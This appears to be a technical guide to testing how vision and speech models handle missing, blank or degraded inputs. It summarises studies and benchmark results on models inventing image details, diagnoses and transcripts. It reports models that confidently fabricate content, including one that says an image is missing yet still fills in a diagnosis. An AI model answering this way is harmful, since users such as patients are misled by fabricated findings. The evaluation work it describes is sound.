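In a hypothetical test of the label assistant, a tester takes 200 sharp photographs of medicine boxes and masks the lower half of the printed strength in each one. As a control, the tester masks part of the manufacturer's address instead. Without a mask, the assistant gives the correct strength for 180 boxes.

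| | Photographs | Control: correct | Strength half covered: correct | Wrong strength | Asks for another photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can read the strength | 130 | 116 | 104 | 14 | 12 |
| People can't read or infer it | 70 | 60 | 16 | 42 | 12 |
| All | 200 | 176 | 120 | 56 | 24 |

Covering the strength lowers accuracy by 30 points. The control mask lowers it by 2, so hiding the digits accounts for the other 28. Most of that loss comes from photographs that people can't read either. On the 130 that people can read, the assistant does only 9 points worse than with the control mask. If 16 of those 130 answers were right with the control mask and wrong with the strength covered, and 4 were the reverse, the 95% margin of error on the 9-point difference is about 7 points either way.

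The second row shows the more serious failure. The assistant should have asked for another photograph in all 70 cases but did so in only 12, and in 42 it stated a wrong strength. The other 16 answers were correct but shouldn't count as successes, because the photographs didn't support them. The tester can check whether those 16 boxes had the most common strength for their drug. If they did, the assistant was probably relying on the language prior.

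## Testing with the image missing

A failed upload leaves the model with a question about an image it never received. Testers can reproduce this by asking about an image without attaching one. The model passes if it responds that the image is missing and fails if it answers as though one were attached.

A model can receive a question without its image, and the user may not know. An upload may time out, someone may forget the attachment, or an app may drop the image when it forwards the question. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) gives examples from clinics, such as a patient's record that arrives without the scan. An app may also resend only the text after a photograph is rejected for being too large.

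### Questions about images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions for this test. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, licence plates, handwriting, birds and paintings. They sent the questions without images to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The researchers counted replies that did neither as mirages.

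The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. Telling them to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in model evaluations, raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most of them. Telling them that the message had one attachment had the same effect. The companies' own chat apps produced fewer mirages than their APIs, but adding the line about an attachment removed that advantage.

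The models invented specific details for the missing images. Gemini 3 Pro gave BYR 3342 as the number on a Texas licence plate and an exact count of 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a microscope slide as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, each with matching anatomical detail.

The rates may be somewhat too high, because the judge counts any confident reply that doesn't mention the missing image as a mirage, even if the reply describes nothing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar judge with human labelers, who agreed with only about half of the mirages it reported. That sample included cases with the wrong image, and this judge isn't given images, so its error on Phantom-0 is probably smaller.

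Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. The model named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, although those were among the most common individual results. Some diagnoses, such as melanoma and a severe type of heart attack, would call for urgent action. However, the prompt falsely said that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which encourages the model to name a disease. Scans that people ask about also show disease more often than scans of the general population would. Comparing these diagnoses with the model's diagnoses of real scans would show whether it exaggerates disease.

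### How wording changes the mirage rate

Vohra gave newer models a similar prompt, including the false statement about an attachment. The models had to reply using a form with a diagnosis field, which they could leave empty. Some prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. Vohra collected 100 replies to each version.

- GPT-5.4 named a diagnosis in 11% of chest X-ray replies and 19% of skin replies when the prompt didn't describe the patient. With a description, it did so in about half of the skin replies and in 34 to 64% of the X-ray replies, depending on the race given.
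- Gemini 3.1 Pro named one in about 6% of X-ray replies without a description, and in at most 3% of replies to any version with one.
- Claude Opus 4.7 never named one without a description, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies to a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it declined every time.

The same change barely affected GPT-5.4, so a test with only one wording could miss Claude's problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than Gemini 3 Pro had in the Stanford study, but the option to leave the field empty may have made declining easier.

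In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude said in the explanation that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. An auditor who read only the explanations would count these replies as refusals, but an app that read only the diagnosis field would pass on a diagnosis. Vohra and Ravikiran also audited medical forms of this kind in *Absent-byte diagnoses* (2026), which Vohra and Xu cite as evidence that models diagnose without an image.

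*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) found a similar gap when it replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder. The model pointed out the blank image on 35 questions but declined to answer only four to six. Questioning the answers didn't expose the unsupported ones, since a vague expression of doubt changed 62.5% of the answers given with real images and 51.8% of those given with blank ones.

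These rates may not apply to models released later in 2026. Vohra and Xu tested some of those, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but with images that had lost detail rather than no image. Since one word can change the rate from 94% to zero, testers need to measure it with their own model and prompts.

### Benchmark scores without images

Models sometimes answer questions about an image correctly without seeing it. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard tests, and four models kept, on average, 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across the tests and was highest on medical ones.

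The ratio of a model's accuracy without images to its accuracy with them includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them still gets about 50%, so it keeps about 71% of its accuracy. The visual gain, which is the difference of about 20 points between the two scores, shows more clearly how much the images add.

The table shows the percentage of questions that three of the models answered correctly. MicroVQA is about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM is about medical cases, and the last column is for a cleaned version of each test.

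| Test and model | With images | Without images | Cleaned test, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
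| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |

Asadi and colleagues state that in every combination they tested, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding images. The table has two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro, on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. On MicroVQA, the model scored 32.1 without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The no-image scores here come from their counts for the cleaning procedure, which may be from a different run.

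They then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, leaving out the X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This model can't diagnose anyone, because it has no way to tell a healthy patient from a sick one when the question and options are the same. Its score shows that the wording of the questions and options reveals many of the answers. For example, the writers of a hypothetical test might tend to make the correct option the most specific one. The held-out questions were produced in the same way as the training questions, so patterns learned in training also work on them. Radiologists reading the X-rays would have had little reason to look for such patterns.

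### Removing the questions that text can answer

To make existing tests depend more on their images, Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Ask every model in the comparison all the questions without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the test's training questions and the removed ones, then remove any further questions it can answer.
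4. Compare the models on the remaining questions, with images.

Without the optional step, this removed 74 to 77% of the questions in the three tests.

Many of the removed questions may have been sound. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. The procedure also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer, because models that follow the text get them wrong. The cleaned MicroVQA scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing, but that doesn't prove that the models can't interpret microscope images.

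GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped order on two of the three cleaned tests, but the new gaps between them, 1.1 points on 428 questions and 2.0 points on 514, were small enough to be chance. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned scores only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, so a tester who adds another model has to repeat the procedure.

### Guessing and answering as if an image were there

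Test builders often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image silently. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with silent removal in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the model did equally well under both methods.

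The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told the image is missing, but also uses hidden patterns in the test when it answers as though there were an image. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the added instruction did more than tell the model that the image was missing. It also asked the model to explain its answer, and it contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image. GPT-5.1 may also have declined some questions, which would lower its score. A better comparison would ask for explanations in both conditions, count refusals separately and include other models.

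Testers find more questions that a model can answer without the image when they remove the image without telling the model. To measure the visual gain, they should therefore leave the prompt's wording unchanged.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled an answer from either of two open models mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They labelled it non-mirage-like if the model's output without the image stated that one was needed. They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activity while the image was present. So that the probes could not rely on the topic, they used pairs of paraphrased questions about the same image that had received different labels.

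Probes on the models' main internal signal were right 57 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the text of the answers did worse in each comparison. Another probe, which used the difference in activity with and without the image, was right over 95% of the time on radiology questions. That result is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing the answers with and without the image.

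Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that models sometimes answer from the text alone and sometimes form an internal "spurious image" and answer from that. They found no mirage signal in the encoder or the connector, so any such image would have to form inside the language model. Their labels are uncertain, since an answer can be the same with or without the image because the real image matches the most likely guess.

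### Why training doesn't prevent mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to two features of ordinary training. The first concerns the training loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. If A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, then the best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

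H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer when only the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known too. Suppose the question alone determines the answer for 90% of the training examples, while the other 10% have two equally likely answers and only the image shows which is correct. A model that ignores the image lacks one bit of information on a tenth of the examples, or 0.1 bits on average. This gap is so small that training puts little pressure on the model to use the image.

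This explains mirages better for some kinds of image than for others. Across the ten kinds in the study, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. Where the gain is large, a model that ignores images scores much lower.

The second feature applies even to a model that reads images perfectly. Ordinary training includes no questions with missing or unrelated images, so how the model would respond to them doesn't affect the loss. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had been given the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. Since people tend to collect and ask about images that show something notable, this could also explain the bias towards disease. But they assume the model behaves this way rather than deriving it from the loss.

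### Training models to decline

The proposed remedy, TIDE, has two training stages. The first trains the connector to match each question with its own image rather than with others. The second pairs each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trains the model to answer when the image is correct and decline otherwise.

The researchers applied this to ten open models in 15 training runs. On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate in cases without a valid image fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Human checks suggest that their judge overcounts mirages, so the true rates are probably lower. The table gives average percentages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

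| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a black image | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Mirages with an unrelated image | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Mirages with a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Needless refusals with the correct image | 2.6 | 14.8 |

Needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across those four runs. In one run of InternVL3-8B, they reached 44%, and accuracy on valid images fell from 53% to 36%. Developers can adjust how readily a trained model declines to answer, which in one case reduced needless refusals from 29% to 10%, with a mirage rate of 10%.

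The benefit came mainly from the examples with invalid images. Training Qwen only on questions with their correct images raised its mirage rate to 96%. Adding black images to the training eliminated mirages on black images, but the rate on wrong images was still 92%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77%. Without a filter on its inputs, the first stage made mirages more common. It also uses a different loss from the one in the researchers' proof, and mirages stayed near their original level when the model was trained with the proof's loss.

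Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often images are missing. Suppose 250 of the label assistant's 100,000 monthly requests arrive with a black image. At Qwen's average rates, the training would prevent about 180 mirages and cause about 12,000 extra refusals of good photographs. An app can easily detect a black or missing file itself. It is harder to detect a photograph of the wrong medicine box, and the training helped least when the wrong image was the same kind as the right one.

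### When only the decisive part is missing

An image can also be missing only a detail that the model needs. SciFigBench, the test in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, blurs one label or value in a scientific chart and leaves the rest sharp. In 228 of its charts, the model can't infer the blurred content from the rest of the chart, so it should say that it can't read it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 71% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 8%. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96%, so it sometimes admitted the problem and answered anyway. When the label "Academic Funding" was blurred, it answered "Customer Support", which was not in the chart. The two models were almost equally good at describing clear charts, so ordinary quality scores would not have revealed the difference.

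In another 215 charts, a model could work out the blurred content from its surroundings, such as the scale on an axis. Depending on the model, 14 to 66% of the answers given for these charts were correct, compared with 5 to 14% when the surroundings didn't help.

Asking a model to describe the image before diagnosing may help it decline when the evidence it needs is missing. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images, and the model MedGemma-4B declined to diagnose in 12% of cases. When the prompt asked for a description first, the model declined in 72%. Testers should also try this prompt on uncovered images to see whether it causes needless refusals.

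It is hard to remove a detail from an image completely. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) erased lesions from medical images and had physicians check the results. On the ten cleanest images, nine leading models still reported the lesion in 26% of cases overall (95% range 10 to 42%). On 13 images where most of the physicians could still see the lesion, the models reported it in 82% of cases. Without the physicians' check, those answers would have been counted as mirages.

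*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) uses "mirage" more broadly, for any substantive answer given once damage passes the level at which a model becomes unreliable on average. Such an answer can be correct and based on what remains visible, so the paper's mirage rates aren't comparable with those from Phantom-0.

### Five versions of one request

For the label assistant, a tester can send the same question about a tablet's strength with five different inputs.

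| Input | Correct response |
|---|---|
| No photograph | Says that no photograph arrived |
| A black picture | Says that the picture is blank |
| A photograph of a street | Says that it shows no medicine |
| The same drug in another strength | States the strength on that box |
| The original photograph | States the original strength |

The fourth version shows whether the answer changes with the picture. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses a similar check with X-rays that have opposite correct answers. Models that ignored the image never changed their answer. The fifth version shows how often the assistant refuses a good photograph.

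The tester should use the app's own instructions and several wordings from real users, and check both the field the app displays and the explanation.

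## Testing speech and sound: noise, echo and silence

The label assistant also takes spoken questions. A fan may hum behind the user's voice, the kitchen may echo, or the network may drop the word "not". Testers can add these faults to clean recordings with known transcripts, much as they corrupt images in graded steps. They also need recordings in which nobody speaks, because some models write a sentence when given silence.

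### Mixing noise at a chosen level

Testers describe the amount of noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the wanted sound relative to the noise, in decibels. A recording's power is the average of its squared sample values. If the speech has power Pₛ and the noise has power Pₙ, then

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(Pₛ / Pₙ).

At 0 dB the two are equally powerful, and each 10 dB is a factor of ten. Multiplying every noise sample by g multiplies the noise power by g². The factor that gives a chosen SNR is therefore

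g = √(Pₛ / (Pₙ × 10^(SNR/10))).

Suppose samples run from −1 to 1, the speech has a power of 0.01 and the noise has a power of 0.0025. For an SNR of 5 dB, the tester multiplies the noise by g = √(0.01 / (0.0025 × 3.16)) = 1.12 and adds it to the speech. For −20 dB, g is 20 and the noise power becomes 1, so about a third of the samples would fall outside the range. The tester then has to turn down the whole mixture before saving it, which leaves the SNR unchanged.

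The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) depends on which part of the recording the tester uses to measure speech power. If a ten-second recording contains four seconds of talking and is otherwise silent, its average power is only 40% of the power during the words. If the tester uses that average to mix in noise at 0 dB, the SNR while the person is speaking is about 4 dB. At the same SNR, a fan's hum also masks fewer consonants than white noise does, because the hum is mostly low-frequency while white noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies.

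Artificial mixtures of speech and noise also leave out the Lombard effect, which is people's tendency to speak louder and more slowly in a noisy room. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) lists this as a limitation of such mixtures.

### Simulating echo, clipping, phone lines and lost packets

An echo is a delayed, weaker copy of the voice. For a single reflection, the tester computes

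y[t] = x[t] + a × x[t − d],

where x is the clean recording, a is the strength of the reflection and d is its delay in samples. A wall 17 metres away returns the voice after about 0.1 seconds, or 1,600 samples at 16,000 a second. A real room produces thousands of reflections. To capture them, testers record the room's response to a sharp click, then add one delayed and scaled copy of the speech for every sample of that response.

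To simulate clipping, the tester amplifies the recording and limits every value to the range −1 to 1. The share of samples clipped is a better severity setting than the amplification, because recordings differ in loudness.

A traditional phone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. To simulate one, the tester filters out all other frequencies, reduces the recording to 8,000 samples a second, applies a phone network's compression, and converts the result back to the model's input rate. This removes much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f". Zolkepli's tests don't include this condition, although much of the audio in commercial use comes from phone lines.

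Voice calls send sound in packets, often 20 milliseconds long. The simplest simulation silences each packet independently, say with a probability of 10%. A short "not" might last eight packets, and the chance of losing all eight this way is one in 100 million, so this simulation would almost never produce the failure in the register, where a missing word changes the question. Real losses come in bursts. If each lost packet has an 80% chance of being followed by another and the overall loss stays at 10%, the chance of losing the whole word is 0.1 × 0.8⁷, or about 2%. Call software often fills gaps by repeating or fading the previous sound, so testers should include that step if the real service does.

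As with images, distortions should be applied in the order they would affect a real signal: echo, noise, clipping at the microphone, phone-line effects and then packet loss.

### How noise affects transcripts

Testers usually score transcripts by the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100%, because a model can add any number of words. It also weights every word equally. Dropping "not" from a 12-word question reverses its meaning but gives a WER of only 8%, so testers should count errors in drug names, numbers and negations separately.

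*AHELM* (2025) compared 14 general audio models with three systems in which a dedicated speech recogniser passes a transcript to GPT-4o. Its noise test adds random or environmental noise, each at three levels, to audiobook recordings. The table compares the results with the same systems' WER on clear English sentences from the FLEURS collection. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different sentences.

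| System | WER on noisy speech (%) | WER on clear speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe, then GPT-4o | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Whisper, then GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 39.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o Audio, December 2024 | 45.1 | 3.9 |

On clear speech, GPT-4o Audio did as well as the best systems, but on noisy speech it got nearly half the words wrong. The three systems with dedicated recognisers ranked second, third and fifth on noisy speech, and *AHELM* suggests that their specialised design may explain this.

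A model can have a high WER partly because it adds words to the transcript, not because it mishears the speech. When asked for only the transcript, Qwen2-Audio sometimes began with "The speech is in English, saying". Those six words add 30 percentage points to the WER of a 20-word sentence, even if the rest is perfect. *AHELM* also reports a single average over both kinds of noise and all three levels, so it doesn't show where each system starts to fail. The tests ran in the first half of 2025, and newer models may do better.

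### Echo and lost packets in Chinese conversations

In *VCB Bench*, Hu and colleagues measured how damaged audio affects a model's answers rather than its transcripts. Where possible, the same speaker recorded each request twice, once normally and once under the condition being tested. They added packet loss afterwards with software. GPT-4o rated a transcript of each model's spoken reply.

Among the environmental conditions, echo and packet loss did the most harm, while outdoor noise and public announcements did less. Echo halved Step-Audio 2 mini's score, from 76 to 38 out of 100. Across the whole robustness test, echo, fast speech and elderly speakers caused the largest drops, each lowering GLM-4-Voice's score from over 80 to below 40. Speakers' grammatical mistakes barely affected the best models.

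Echo may be so harmful because it consists of the speaker's own voice. A model can learn to separate speech from a steady hum, but an echo has the same pitch and frequencies as the words it covers. Hu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The overall environmental score understates the damage from some conditions. More than half of the 522 environmental recordings have voices or music in the background, and only 80 have packet loss. Qwen3-Omni scored 85.6 on all the environmental recordings but 78.5 on the group that includes echo. The second figure is more relevant to an assistant used in tiled kitchens and bathrooms.

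### When a small drop doesn't show good hearing

In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) added white noise at five levels to recordings paired with questions about speech, music and everyday sounds. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, the model that reported a nonexistent bleating goat. Both models' accuracy held until the signal-to-noise ratio fell to 0 dB and then dropped sharply.

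The researchers also had the models explain their reasoning. Another language model scored how closely each explanation matched the one for the clean recording, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). The table gives the average scores on questions about animal sounds and on MMAU, a broader test of audio understanding.

| Recording | Audio Flamingo 3, animals | Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni, animals | Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU |
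|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at 20 dB | 4.41 | 4.44 | 4.58 | 4.33 |
| Noise at −20 dB | 2.89 | 3.57 | 2.45 | 3.22 |
| Complete silence | 3.01 | 3.65 | 2.35 | 3.39 |

At −20 dB the noise has 100 times the power of the recording, yet Audio Flamingo 3's explanations on MMAU still resembled the originals. Mousavi and colleagues report that Audio Flamingo 3 described sounds that weren't there, while Qwen2.5-Omni often responded that it couldn't hear anything. The similarity scores don't count invented sounds. An explanation that mostly discusses the answer options would also resemble the original, which may be why both models scored higher on MMAU than on animal sounds.

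The wording of a question can help a model answer it as well as explain the answer. In *AHELM*, systems that gave GPT-4o only a transcript were among the best at detecting emotion, because the speaker's words often revealed the feeling without the tone of voice. Adding noise to such a test would mainly show whether a system can still make out the words.

A tester can check how much a model relies on sound by repeating the questions with silent audio. The audio gain, like the visual gain, is the model's accuracy with the original recordings minus its accuracy with silence. If the gain is only a few points, a small drop in accuracy when noise is added is weak evidence that the model can understand noisy audio. A tester can also ask the model whether each recording is clear enough to answer the question, and compare its replies for clean and damaged copies. A model that calls every recording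 clear can't warn users when the audio is too damaged to give a reliable answer.

### Why Whisper writes sentences over silence

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is a useful case because researchers have studied its response to silence in detail and people still download its large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month. A silent recording gives little evidence for any particular word, so the language prior determines what Whisper writes, as it did with the blurred digits on the metformin box.

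Whisper's training made this worse. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text from the internet, without checking every pair by hand. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain that silence, noise or music may have been paired with unrelated text. For example, a video's closing music might have a subtitle thanking the viewers. The model could then learn to write such phrases when nobody speaks.

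A recogniser with a different design can avoid much of the problem. A system based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) assigns each short slice of sound either a piece of text or a "blank", so it can output blanks during silence. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran a CTC system and Whisper on 8,732 short clips of city sounds from the UrbanSound8K collection. The CTC system produced text for 13.5% of the clips, and Whisper did so for nearly all of them. The two systems were also trained on different data, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

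Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and OpenAI's software can use this estimate to discard a transcript. But the same decoder produces both the estimate and the text, and it can be wrong about both with high confidence. Some software that companies use to run Whisper omits the check. Zolkepli gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for serving models.

### What Whisper invents, and for whom

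For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues transcribed more than 13,000 clips of real speech from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia. An average over all users can therefore hide a greater risk for people whose speech is impaired.

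Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, silence, animals, machines and other sounds. They excluded clips labelled as containing voices or music. Whisper still produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the clips. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Others credited subtitles to a volunteer community, which fits the explanation that these phrases come from video subtitles.

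Clip length strongly affected how often Whisper wrote text. The researchers cut or repeated 200 sounds to fixed lengths, and Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% at 10 seconds, 27% at 20 and 62% at 30. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths. A tester who used only 10-second clips would miss most of these cases.

Silence or noise around real speech can also cause a model to invent text. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added sound before the speech, after it or both. They detected loops or known invented phrases in 0.3% of the transcripts when they added one second of sound, and in 44.5% when they added 30 seconds. The rate rose noticeably once a recording exceeded 30 seconds, which is the length of the pieces Whisper processes.

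### Silence and speech in one test

Zolkepli built a larger test that measures both invented and missing words. It contains 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room, at six noise levels and seven lengths. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 26 of them (61.9%) and only punctuation for the other 16. Counting punctuation as output would raise the rate to 100%, so a published rate means little unless the counting rule is given.

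The test also includes 6,267 clips of artificial voices speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. For these clips, the correct response is to transcribe the phrase. The table compares three OpenAI versions of Whisper with two that the company Mesolitica trained further on Malaysian speech, with non-speech audio in the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Words on room tone | Words on other non-speech sounds | Spoken phrases recovered | WER on clear English |
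|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7 | 98.8 | 63.6 | 4.5 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9 | 89.9 | 69.8 | 3.5 |
| Whisper turbo | 59.5 | 80.7 | 68.0 | 3.5 |
| Malaysian large-v2 | 35.7 | 76.0 | 31.3 | 3.5 |
| Malaysian turbo | 16.7 | 9.3 | 41.1 | 10.6 |

The Malaysian turbo model would score best on a test with only silent recordings, but it recovered far fewer spoken phrases than the turbo model it is based on. It also produced no text for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase.

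Zolkepli concludes that the model learned to avoid writing text instead of learning to detect silence. The recovery figures alone don't prove this, because about 92% of the synthetic phrase collection is in languages other than English, and both Malaysian models had lost much of their ability in languages outside their extra training. The missing repetitions are stronger evidence, as is a comparison in which Zolkepli added two seconds of room tone before and after each phrase. Recovery fell from 41.1% to 35.4% for the Malaysian turbo model, but only from 69.8% to 68.5% for large-v3.

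### Why some collections hide the problem

Zolkepli also ran large-v3 on existing speech and sound collections and counted two signs of invented text that can be detected without a human transcript: six or more repetitions of the same token, and words transcribed from a recording in which a separate speech detector found no speech.

| Collection | Type of recording | Clips with either sign (%) |
|---|---|---|
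| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70 |
| AMI | Meetings recorded with distant microphones | 2.94 |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 0.41 |
| Earnings-22 | Conference calls | 0.39 |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 0.05 |
| People's Speech, clean | Curated speech | 0.01 |

GigaSpeech and AudioSet both contain YouTube audio, but GigaSpeech's makers cut the audio into segments that contain speech, which removed most of the silence and background sound that trigger the failure. Most of the gap between the two datasets probably reflects how many clips contain no speech, rather than how well Whisper handles a given clip. A company that tests a recogniser on neatly cut sentences could likewise find almost no invented text, then see it daily when users leave the microphone on.

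Zolkepli gathered clips with these signs into a separate test set. On 4,421 of its clips without speech, large-v3 wrote words 99.9% of the time. That figure isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because Zolkepli chose the clips partly based on large-v3's failures.

### Why training on silence alone fails

The obvious remedy, training the model on silent recordings with empty transcripts, rewards any change that makes an empty transcript more likely. The easiest such change is to output less text for every recording, including those with speech.

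The odds from the metformin example show what goes wrong. Suppose a quiet "thank you" supplies evidence of 20 to 1 that someone spoke. If training has moved the prior to 50 to 1 in favour of writing nothing, without making the model better at detecting speech, the combined odds are 2.5 to 1 for an empty transcript, and the model leaves out real speech.

In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues retrained Whisper's whole decoder on non-speech audio alone. The share of city-sound clips with any output fell to 0.01%, but the WER on real speech rose to 100%, the same as for a model that never outputs a word.

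Zolkepli addressed this by adding recordings in which the invented phrases are actually spoken. The words "thank you" then appear in training both as an error and as a correct transcript, so the model can tell the two apart only by using the sound. Zolkepli merged four public lists into 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages. Most had occurred only once and were often garbled fragments, so Zolkepli generated speech only for phrases seen at least twice. After quality checks, 22,845 clips were available for training.

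Zolkepli then trained 33 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same settings, but only one had the spoken phrases in its training mixture. Adding the phrases made the model output fewer words on the voice-free clips in 31 pairs and recover more of the spoken phrases in 32. The table shows the pair that includes the model Zolkepli judged best. Its FLEURS results cover 58 languages and are scored by errors per character.

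| Model | Words on voice-free clips (%) | Spoken phrases recovered (%) | WER on clear English (%) | Character errors on FLEURS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9 | 69.8 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Trained without spoken phrases | 15.0 | 51.1 | 4.1 | 68.0 |
| Trained with spoken phrases | 47.8 | 82.7 | 4.1 | 39.8 |

This is one of the two pairs in which the spoken phrases made the model less quiet. It still shows the value of those phrases, because the quieter model missed many more real phrases. The better model wrote words for only one of the 42 room-tone clips, but with so few clips, the true rate at which it does this could be as high as about 13%.

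The experiment doesn't show how much the particular phrases matter, because removing them also raised the share of empty transcripts in the training mixture from 47% to 77%. A third mixture that replaced the phrases with the same number of ordinary short sentences would show whether any additional speech helps as much. The training and test phrases also came from artificial voices, so some of the gain in recovery may come from familiarity with those voices. Every model in the experiment did worse than the original on FLEURS, a decline that didn't appear in the English test.

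The problem may also affect other speech recognisers. Developers often train smaller models on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out suspected inventions. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes the examples a model would need to learn when to output nothing, but didn't test the resulting models. Wang and colleagues, however, cite a finding that one such model, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

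### Changes inside Whisper

Three groups have tried to reduce the text Whisper invents by making small changes inside the model. In each decoder layer, Wang and colleagues retrained three of the 20 attention heads, which weigh different parts of the input. Aparin and colleagues left the weights unchanged and adjusted a few features of the encoder's output. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, removed from the decoder's internal values a pattern that had accompanied invented text. All three groups tested large-v3 on the same city sounds and on clear English from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The table gives percentages.

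| Change | City sounds counted as failures, before | After | WER on LibriSpeech, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.97 | 15.51 | 2.12 | 2.19 |
| Aparin and colleagues | 95.98 | 19.88 | 2.11 | 3.70 |
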